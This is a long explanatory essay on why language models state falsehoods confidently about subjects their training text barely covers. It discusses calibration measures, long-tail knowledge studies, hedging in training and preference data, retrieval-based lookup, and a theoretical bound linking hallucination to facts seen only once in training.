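# Can a language model be trained to express uncertainty about subjects its training data barely covers?

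## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers train on a very large body of writing. That writing covers some subjects extensively and others hardly at all, yet the models tend to answer questions about both in the same confident tone. Researchers disagree about how far training can change this. It is hard to do for subjects that the training text barely mentions, because the text also contains almost no examples of people expressing doubt about them.

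In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI and the first author of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told the model to give a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A stranger to Kalai would have said "I don't know", and an acquaintance who vaguely remembered the date might have said "some time in autumn".

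Researchers call a plausible, confidently stated falsehood a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, "What does PGGB stand for?" The models gave three unrelated expansions, all wrong, including the name of a closed-end investment fund. A reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for the context.

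### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining they run a huge collection of text through it, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. If $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ the distribution the model has learned, the quantity that training lowers is

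$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)].$$

This formula has no term for truth. People who write "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" usually have a date to put next. A model whose training text never included this birthday therefore lowers its loss by spreading probability over the days of the year. Its loss would be higher if it predicted "I don't know", which hardly ever follows such a phrase. The spread reflects the model's uncertainty, since no single day gets much probability, but the user never sees it. The program picks one date from the spread and prints it as flatly as it would print Einstein's birthday, which the training text repeats many times and which models seldom get wrong.

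Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, they supply example answers and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can teach the model to say "I don't know" at this stage, but human ratings can discourage it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the human preference ratings used in post-training in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found that the raters were biased against text expressing uncertainty.

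### Three kinds of gap

A language model may lack knowledge of a whole subject or only of a particular fact within a subject it knows well. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web-scale training text as following a steep power law, in which a few facts appear constantly and most appear seldom. The most common gap is therefore probably a rare fact within a well-covered subject. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007 and attributed to three different universities. None had the right title or year. The models are familiar with computer science dissertations, and each invented title sounds like one, but they lacked this particular fact.

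A subject is underrepresented when a whole region, language, custom or class of facts appears rarely or never in the training text. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in eleven language groups. One question, in Malay, is about how many times mourners at Murut Kolor funerals strike the taliwi gong at the end for a man and how many for a woman. A model that lacks this number probably also lacks most related facts. An audit of the 913 non-English questions found direct English evidence for only 43 of them. In 47.3% of wrong answers on the test, the model had mixed up a cultural practice, belief or symbol, typically by substituting a nearby or more widely known one.

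Both gaps are cases of absent knowledge, meaning that the model cannot produce a fact because training never supplied it or supplied it too rarely for the model to retain. An invented thing is a stranger case, because there is no fact to supply. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, gave a small model trained on Classical Chinese the opening of a false chronicle entry. It said that in 1057 the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination, which is true, and presented the art of flying, which is invented. The model continued the entry in period style, writing that the emperor read the work and approved, and that Su Shi's new records went to the history office.

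The honest response to the flying poet is "there is no record of that", which asserts more than "I don't know". But a model cannot tell from its training text alone whether an event never happened or happened and went unrecorded. Researchers like to test with invented things because this guarantees that the fact is absent. A good result on these tests may not carry over to subjects like Murut funerals, where the facts exist but the training text says little about them.

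### Two sources of uncertainty, and how a model expresses it

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would remove it. A model's uncertainty about Kalai's birthday is an example. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, because the outcome is random or several answers are valid, so it would remain however much data the model had. A well-informed model asked to name a French city should spread its probability over Paris, Lyon and many others.

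Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are easy to confuse in a model's output because both can appear as probability spread over many continuations. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all answer the same question correctly but require different next-word predictions. Spread over those three reflects the choice of phrasing, not ignorance of the answer. The opposite mistake, taking a low spread as a sign of knowledge, is more dangerous. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a class of wrong answers that have low aleatoric scores and that only a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty can flag.

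Users can't see a model's internal computation, only its expressed confidence, which is the degree of certainty its output conveys in words ("probably", "I'm fairly certain") or as a number. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that human speakers choose such phrases based on their relationship with the other person as well as on what they know, and that training data biases what language models express. Abstention is the limiting case, in which the model declines to answer a question because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Over-abstention is declining questions the model could have answered correctly. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate but would be useless, so any method for teaching uncertainty has to limit both hallucination and over-abstention.

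### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of the answers a calibrated model gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Dawid on weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The same test applies to the probabilities a model computes and to the confidence it expresses, and the results can differ. Calibration can also change during training. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show probabilities that were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

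The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $n$ answers into $K$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_k|$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_k)$ the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_k)$ their average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers at three levels of confidence, so that seven of the ten bins stay empty:

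| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 45 points | 45 × 0.4 = 18 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0 points | 0 × 0.4 = 0 |
| 55% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 45 points | 45 × 0.2 = 9 |

The ECE is 27 percentage points. Average confidence over the ten answers is 79% and average accuracy is 70%, a difference of only 9 points, because the underconfident answers at 55% partly offset the overconfident ones at 95%. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in different bins can't offset each other.

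It doesn't stop overconfidence and underconfidence from offsetting each other inside a bin, which matters a lot for rare subjects. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence, of which 950 concern well-covered subjects and 50 concern local customs. It gets 890 of the 950 right and 10 of the 50. That makes 900 right out of 1,000, or exactly 90%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model is right only 20% of the time on local customs. Its slight underconfidence on the large group (93.7% accuracy) offsets a 70-point gap on the small one. Even if accuracy on the large group were exactly 90%, the ECE would be only 3.5 points, and few people would look further.

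Measurements on the neglected subjects alone look very different. Chen and colleagues asked models to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer, in a prompt that warned them about cultural blind spots and against overstating their knowledge. For most models, accuracy stayed between 20% and 50% even where stated confidence was above 90%. The paper describes the best-calibrated model, a version of GPT-5.2, as reasonably calibrated, but its ECE of 34.1 points is a large error. Some of the gap comes from how the test was made. The builders tried candidate questions on three models and sent those the models usually got right back for review, where they might be revised or replaced. Filtering questions this way will make almost any model look overconfident, but it is unlikely to explain why the warning had so little effect.

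### The argument that each subject needs its own examples

There is a pessimistic argument about all this, and it runs in four steps.

1. Training text rarely expresses uncertainty about the subjects it lacks.
2. Models learn to express what their examples express.
3. So developers must teach uncertainty about a missing subject with examples on that subject.
4. Nobody can write those examples without knowing what is missing.

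People write mostly about what they know, so when a subject is missing from the text, admissions of ignorance about it are missing too. For example, people who have never heard of the taliwi gong don't write pages saying so, and the few who write about Murut funerals mostly know how many times the gong is struck.

The Classical Chinese experiment offers unusually direct evidence that models express what their examples express. Chen and colleagues trained a model of 318 million parameters from scratch on classical texts, with no post-training, and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" in its output. They appeared in 8.3% of continuations on familiar material and 3.5% on unfamiliar material, the opposite of what we would expect if they signalled ignorance. The pattern comes from the old histories, where ministers say "this foolish minister does not know" out of courtesy and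 then answer in detail. The model reproduced the courtesy where it recognised the setting. GPT-2, an older English model family trained on web text, hedged at about the same low rate on known and unknown questions, and Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and other web text almost never hedged at all.

The researchers call the reversal only suggestive because the models are small, they measured hedging by counting keywords, and the Chinese figures come from seven snapshots of a single training run. The more robust finding is that none of the eight models hedged significantly more when they lacked knowledge. This fits an earlier interpretation of larger models in *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023). That paper found that expressions of uncertainty in a popular pretraining dataset are associated with answers on question-and-answer websites, and suggested that models may be copying how people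 write there, regardless of how much the models know.

The final claim, that nobody can write the examples without knowing what is missing, resembles a problem in older machine learning. Rudner and Toner describe a program that reads handwritten zip codes. If it is given an image of a squashed bug, it must still divide its probability among the ten digits. Developers can't easily add a "none of the above" option, because the program would have to learn that option from data, and they have no data representing everything that isn't a digit.

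Developers of language models are somewhat better off, because they can ask a model questions with known answers, see which it gets wrong, and train it to abstain on those, as the fine-tuning methods do. But someone must first write the questions and answers. The 1,064 questions in MSQA required native-speaking annotators, expert inspectors and several rounds of checking, and they leave out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish, among many other languages. Developers still can't test a model this way on a subject that no one has thought to write questions about.

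### The reply: one general rule

The main reply disputes the inference that a model needs separate examples of uncertainty for each subject. If text rarely shows doubt and models imitate their text, it follows only that a model needs *some* examples of uncertainty. Requiring examples about the subject in question adds an assumption about how models generalise. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about obscure chess players. The model might learn to be unsure about obscure chess players, or it might learn to be unsure whenever it lacks the knowledge. Both rules fit every training example, and they give different results only on subjects the training never touched, such as Murut funerals. If the model has learned the general rule, the developer doesn't have to list the subjects it lacks knowledge about.

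For this training to work, the model must contain some signal that knowledge is missing. Researchers look for a familiarity signal, an internal activation pattern that differs between things the model has learned about and things it has not. A cruder indicator is perplexity, which rises as the probability the model assigns to a text falls. Chen and colleagues found an average perplexity of 31.3 for 92 prompts about real events and 74.7 for 92 prompts about fabricated ones. Prompts that attached a fictional deed to a real figure, such as Su Shi flying, averaged 132.8. Six of their eight models showed a similar separation, but the two smallest Japanese models did not.

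Fabricated events therefore have higher perplexity than real ones on average, but the two groups overlap a lot. Based on the published means and spreads, and assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen fabricated event would have higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one only about three times in four. In the largest GPT-2 model, for example, the prompt that Napoleon was the first person to send an email had a perplexity of 7.9, below the average of 10.2 for real events. Perplexity also reflects how smoothly a sentence reads, so a fluent false statement can score as low as a true one.

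Training must then be able to teach the model to put the signal into words. Pretraining alone does not always do this. In the Classical Chinese model, the separation between real and invented events grew over training, but the amount of hedging did not change. Explicit training has worked better. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. Its statements were well calibrated on the kind of question used in training and moderately calibrated when the questions changed.

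The dispute is over "moderately", because the rule must still work on subjects the training left out. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those a model was trained on, and they use the term transfer when a behaviour trained on some subjects or tasks appears on others. Rudner and Toner warn that a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not stay so on meaningfully different data. Their example is a medical classifier trained to report high uncertainty on known kinds of image corruption, which may still fail when another hospital uses different equipment. They wrote in 2024, mainly with classifiers in mind, and called "uncertainty generalization" relatively underexplored.

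Transfer could also be partial. An unfamiliar surname stands out in a sentence, but a question about how often mourners strike a gong consists mostly of ordinary words. A model might well have a strong signal that a person is unfamiliar and a weak one that a custom is. It would then still answer confidently about the funeral, even though it had learned the general rule.

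## How often training text covers a subject, and how often it admits ignorance

The pessimistic argument begins with the claim that training text covers some subjects thinly and rarely expresses doubt about them. Researchers can check both parts of this claim by counting. They have counted coverage in detail but have done much less to count expressions of doubt.

### Coverage and accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text using a program that recognises people, places and other named things, then tested models trained on that text. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, correctly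 answered about 25% of questions with ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had few, because the model was already doing badly on those. This is good evidence that the documents produce the knowledge. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues describe a likely mechanism, in which each occurrence of a fact adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and updates from more common text can overwrite the few adjustments that a rare fact gets.

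The document counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their program had marked as relevant, 33% contained the answer, another 27% contained something useful, and the rest contained nothing relevant. They also discarded questions for which the program found no relevant documents, treating these as probable errors. Their results therefore cover subjects that appear rarely in the training data, but not subjects that are absent from it.

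Page views are an easier way to measure coverage. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of each subject in PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions it generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller open model answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so extra size helped little on rare subjects. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a person's nationality from a name, or say "red" when asked for a colour.

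Popularity doesn't fully explain accuracy, either. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was less accurate on obscure entities than on well-known ones. It also reports an accuracy of only 16% on the best-known entities in the academic domain, though even a famous computer scientist is obscure compared with a famous actor.

Newer models show much the same pattern. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave factual answers for 5% of the least-viewed subjects and 52% of the most-viewed. *Beyond Questions* (2026) gives figures for two more recent models, using 200 entities at each of three levels of popularity, with the number of statements Wikidata holds about an entity as the measure. Precision is the share of a model's statements that are right, and recall is the share of the known facts that the model produces:

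| Statements on Wikidata | Share of entities | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 62% | 69.0% | 34.0% | 37.4% | 35.4% |
| 20 to 49 | 33% | 64.2% | 34.0% | 42.8% | 36.8% |
| 50 or more | 5% | 62.2% | 47.2% | 48.0% | 47.2% |

Both models recall more about well-known entities, but GPT-5.4 is more precise about obscure ones, possibly because it makes fewer statements about them. Dividing recall by precision gives roughly the number of statements a model makes per known fact. For GPT-5.4, this ratio is about 0.5 for the most obscure entities and 0.76 for the best known, while for DeepSeek it is above 0.9 for both. GPT-5.4 may therefore be answering more selectively on subjects it has learned less about. This is only an inference from averages, and facts about obscure entities may also be easier to guess,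 such as which country a village is in.

### Coverage and confidence

If a model's confidence fell as fast as its accuracy on rare subjects, users would at least have a warning. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared confidence and accuracy in GPT-3.5 and several Llama and Qwen models, all now fairly old. They asked the models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, and popularity as the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to an entity.

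Confidence fell for less popular films, but in most of the models it was less correlated with popularity than accuracy was. For Qwen2-7B, a film's popularity had a correlation of 0.29 with accuracy and 0.10 with confidence. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 0.20 and 0.14, and for GPT-3.5 both were about 0.09. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of correlations control for slightly different factors. The correlations also measure only how consistently accuracy and confidence change with popularity, not by how much.

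The models were least accurate on basketball, and Ni and colleagues left three Qwen models out of that test because their accuracy was too low. The remaining models still gave their wrong answers an average confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.78 for both films and songs across all six models.

The wrong answers suggest why confidence stays high. When GPT-3.5 didn't know where a player was born, it often named a big city. It gave only about 13 different cities for every 100 wrong answers, and the typical wrong city had 186 linked Wikipedia pages, compared with 75 for the typical correct one. The mix-ups in MSQA, where models replaced a local custom with a better-known one, look like the same habit. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for single words, where models with little context lean towards words that are common in the training text.

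For films and songs, confidence in a wrong answer also tended to rise with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both that answer and the subject of the question. For example, a film's producer is often mentioned with the film, so a model may wrongly name the producer when asked who directed it. The model can be familiar with both names without knowing who the director is, which is a problem for any rule that relies on familiarity to trigger uncertainty.

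### What hedging means in text

Hedging words are not scarce in training text. The link between hedging and answers on question-and-answer websites, which *Navigating the Grey Area* reports, comes from posts on Stack Exchange, where Kaitlyn Zhou, Dan Jurafsky and Tatsunori Hashimoto counted both hedges and expressions of certainty:

| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
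|---|---|---|
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |

Certainty was more common among the people asking for help. In the sample posts the researchers read, "I'm sure" often came from someone who was stuck ("I'm sure it's a simple error"), while "I think" often softened a correction. In text like this, a hedge may signal that a competent answer is coming. That would explain why GPT-3 got 56% of trivia questions right when the researchers began its answers with "I would need to double check but maybe it's", but only 42% when they began them with "I'm certain it's".

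Even when people use a hedge to express real doubt, its meaning is vague. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%.

Hedges that mark missing knowledge are probably much rarer than hedges in general. One reason is that people who know nothing about a subject rarely write about it. Another is that writers tend to remove their doubts before they publish, as Seifried (2026) argues in *What if AI Knew When to Say “I Don’t Know”?*, an opinion piece for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He points to Wikipedia as an exception, because its editors attach tags such as "citation needed" and argue about evidence on public talk pages. But those tags mark claims that lack a source, not facts that nobody knew, and an obscure article probably has few editors to add them.

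The other reason would apply even if people wrote down every doubt they had. A writer who says "I don't know" is describing their own knowledge, which may differ from what the model has learned. Suppose someone writes on a forum that they have no idea when the Chrysler Building opened, and another user replies with the year. The model's training data then includes both the admission and the answer. Now suppose the only web page about a local funeral custom is by someone who has attended many such funerals. The writer expresses no doubt, but a model trained on the page once may retain almost none of it. A model that copied both writers would express doubt about the year even if it had learned it, and would sound confident about the custom even if it had retained almost nothing.

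No choice of text could fix this for every model. The BLOOM models all trained on the same text, including the same expressions of uncertainty, yet Kandpal and colleagues found that the largest was more than four times as accurate as the smallest on the best-covered trivia questions. When the smallest model could truthfully say "I don't know," the largest would often know the answer. Examples of uncertainty therefore have to match what a particular model knows, and ordinary text does so only by chance.

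Neither the study by Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto nor the later one by Zhou and colleagues breaks its counts down by subject. It is plausible that admissions of ignorance are especially rare for thinly covered subjects, but the evidence is reasoning about how people write, not a direct count.

### What human raters reward

Post-training could supply the examples that ordinary text lacks, but some of the data used for it favors texts without hedges. Zhou and colleagues examined public collections of paired texts in which one text in each pair was preferred over the other. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. The difference is small, and a dislike of hedging may not fully explain it, since writers may hedge more when their answers are worse.

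The researchers then tested a reward model, an automatic grader that learns to predict human preferences, trained on these collections. They had it score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A slight preference in the data seems to have become a heavy penalty in the reward model, although "I'm certain" also lowered the score, so some of the penalty may have been for extra words.

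The base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, which had only been through pretraining, hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions trained with human feedback did the reverse. So pretraining had taught these models to hedge, though not necessarily at the right moments, and training with human feedback made them sound more certain. This matters because users treat a plain answer as a confident one. In a small experiment, 25 participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty.

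All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Badhe and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect, pushing models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. Which effect occurs depends on what developers reward.

### Looking up the counts

If a model's own confidence is a poor guide on rare subjects, a developer can consult the training text instead. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, built a system that does this with OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text of about 4 trillion tokens is public. Before the model answers, the system counts how often each entity in the question, $e_1, \dots, e_m$, appears in the text. After each sentence of the answer, it picks out the pairs of entities $(h, t)$ that the sentence connects and counts the passages that contain both. It raises a warning if

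$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{freq}(e_i) < 1000 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{(h,t)}\,\mathrm{cooc}(h,t) = 0.$$

Suppose a user asks who directed an obscure film whose title appears 40 times in the training text. That is below the cutoff of 1,000, so the system raises a warning before the model writes anything. If the model then names Mario Camerini, an Italian director, the system searches for passages that mention both him and the film, and raises another warning if it finds none. The example comes from a real error that Min and colleagues describe, in which an earlier method that relied on the model's internal signals showed low uncertainty about Camerini's name and high uncertainty about "II", a token from the question.

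After a warning, the system fetches documents from Wikipedia and the model answers again. On a test of questions that require combining several facts, this raised the smallest OLMo-2 model's score from 20.1% to 32.7%, while the best competing method reached 25.3%. On questions whose entities appeared ten times or fewer in the training text, the gain was between 10 and 17 points, while two methods that relied on the model's own signals gained almost nothing. Those methods became competitive for entities that appeared between 11 and 1,000 times. The model's own signals may therefore be weakest for the subjects its training text covers least, although these scores also depend on how useful the fetched documents were.

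Lookup has several limits:

- **Closed training text.** Most developers don't publish their training text. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's as a stand-in for that of GPT-5-chat and still gained 8.7 points over the best alternative. Large text collections do overlap a lot: Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the document counts from five of them. But their trivia questions were mostly about facts that appear between 100 and 100,000 times, so the overlap may be much weaker for a custom described on a single page.
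- **Paraphrase.** The system matches names exactly, so it can miss a passage that says "NYC" when the answer says "New York City". Min and colleagues accept such false alarms because fetching an unnecessary document costs little. If the warning made the model abstain instead, each false alarm could become a case of over-abstention.
- **Inference.** A model can work out a fact that no document states, such as a poet's nationality from her name, and lookup would flag the correct answer as unsupported. The opposite error is also possible, because a passage may mention a film and a person without saying that the person directed it.

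The question about the taliwi gong shows how lookup can fail on an underrepresented subject. If "taliwi" appeared 10 times and "Murut" 20,000 times, the average would be about 10,000, so the system would raise no warning. The answer is also a number of strokes, and Min and colleagues leave numerical claims to future work. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an alternative that doesn't require named entities because it counts short word sequences and key phrases.

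A model might also be able to estimate the counts itself. Ni and colleagues trained a small program to judge whether a model's answer was right. Given only the model's confidence, the program was correct 77.1% of the time. Adding the model's own estimates of popularity raised this to 79.0%, while adding popularity figures from Wikidata and Wikipedia instead raised it to 83.7%. So the models' estimates helped somewhat, but much less than real counts did.

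Lookup also weakens the last step of the pessimistic argument, that nobody can write examples of uncertainty without knowing what is missing. A developer with access to the training text can automatically list its rare entities, including those in facts that appear only once, which are central to a theorem about hallucination. The developer can then write questions about them. Finding subjects that the text never mentions requires an outside list, such as Wikidata, and the developer would still miss a custom that no such list includes.

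## What can be proved about learning from text alone

Kalai and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that pretrained models would still make some errors on rare facts even if every sentence in the training text were true and the text were full of people saying "I don't know". They first show that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it, then describe questions on which recognition is hopeless.

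### Generating and recognising

Suppose we divide all plausible outputs into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now imagine a test. Half of its statements come from the same source as the training text and half are random picks from $E$, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

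$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and those statements' share of the training text.

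The factor of 2 comes from looking at each kind of misclassification:

- **False statements above the cutoff.** The test includes any particular false statement with probability $1/(2|E|)$. A model that puts this statement above the cutoff generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as often.
- **Valid statements below the cutoff.** The model gives each of these at most $1/|E|$, so together they get at most $|V|/|E|$, which is tiny when errors far outnumber valid statements. But if $\delta$ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the cutoff as the training text does. Since little of this probability goes to valid statements, nearly all of it goes to false ones. The test includes valid statements at half their frequency in the text, so the resulting errors are again about twice the misclassifications.

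For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. The only date it misclassifies is the right one, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the cutoff, so $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. If the model picks a date at random, its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

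The bound is much less severe for spelling or grammar. These follow patterns that a model can learn and apply to new examples, and pretrained models seldom misspell words. A model can also misclassify examples because it is unable to represent a pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of language model that uses only the previous two words. It must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time.

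### The singleton bound

To find out how often a model will face hopeless questions, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from one another. They call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. Roughly speaking, the theorem implies that a calibrated pretrained model will give a wrong date at least 20% of the time when it completes new statements about birthdays.

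The model has seen each of the 200 people's birthdays once and may have memorised them, so these errors are not necessarily about those people. The 200 matter because their number indicates how many people the text has missed. The method comes from Alan Turing and also works for species. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings and 200 are of species seen only once, there are probably many species still to find, and the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

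Training can't depend on a birthday that is absent from the text, so the proof by Kalai and colleagues treats that birthday as if it were chosen at random after training. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, it then does no better than a coin flip at recognising the right date in the test. Doubling the average misclassification rate of 50% on these people gives an error rate of nearly 100% on them.

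The full theorem includes correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. When $N$ is 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the example above only illustrates the idea. With 100 million training examples, of which 20 million are singletons, that term falls to about 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model must then make errors at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate in this case would be at most 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

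Real models can do worse than this ideal learner. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times, so their singleton rate should be low, yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

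The theorem assumes that the questions people ask have the same distribution as the training text. If users ask about local customs more often than the text mentions them, the error rate will be higher than an estimate based on the singleton rate. It may be lower where facts follow patterns that let a model guess correctly.

### Why abstentions in the text don't solve the problem

"I don't know" is a valid response under the theorem, and the training text may contain any number of such responses. Suppose that 40% of the answers to questions about obscure people's birthdays are "I don't know" and 60% are correct dates. When a model that imitates this text is asked about someone it has never seen, it says "I don't know" 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, it gives a random date because it has no information about that person's birthday. The learner that Kalai and colleagues construct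 behaves this way.

Adding more abstentions on questions the text already answers reduces errors only by making the model less useful. If the text with 1,000 birthdays and 200 singletons also contained 1,000 "I don't know" answers, spread evenly over the same questions, the singleton rate would fall from 20% to 10%. But a model that imitates the text would then abstain half the time on every question, including the ones it could answer. Abstentions help without this drawback only on questions that the text never answers, because the model can then learn to abstain on those questions alone.

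This supports part of the pessimistic argument, because imitating people's admissions of ignorance doesn't teach a model to express uncertainty about what it has failed to learn.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out teaching this in post-training. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, and the theorem allows this because of $\delta$. In the example with 40% abstentions, such a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 100%, so $\delta$ is 60 percentage points. Its misclassification rate is 30%, and twice 30% minus 60% is zero, so the theorem doesn't require the model to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues accept the general conclusion that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated.

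"Poorly calibrated" here means only that the model's outputs no longer have the same distribution as the text. The model's expressed confidence could still be perfectly accurate. A model that answers when it knows and abstains when it doesn't is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, even though users want this behaviour.

The learner in the proof would need only a small change to stop hallucinating entirely. It keeps a record of every question the text answered, so a developer could make it abstain on every other question, whatever the subject. Real language models keep no such record, so whether post-training can make them abstain as reliably depends on how well their internal signals can replace it. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after pretraining largely because developers score models in ways that reward guessing.

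### What true statements alone can't teach

A developer might instead add a separate program to detect the model's false statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether such a detector can learn from true statements alone. They describe a game in which the detector's opponent secretly picks one world from a known list of possible worlds, each consisting of the statements that are true in it. The opponent then reveals the chosen world's true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as every one eventually appears.

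The detector can also check whether the language model would output any particular statement. After each step it guesses whether the model's possible outputs include anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are right from some step onward, and it does not have to identify that step.

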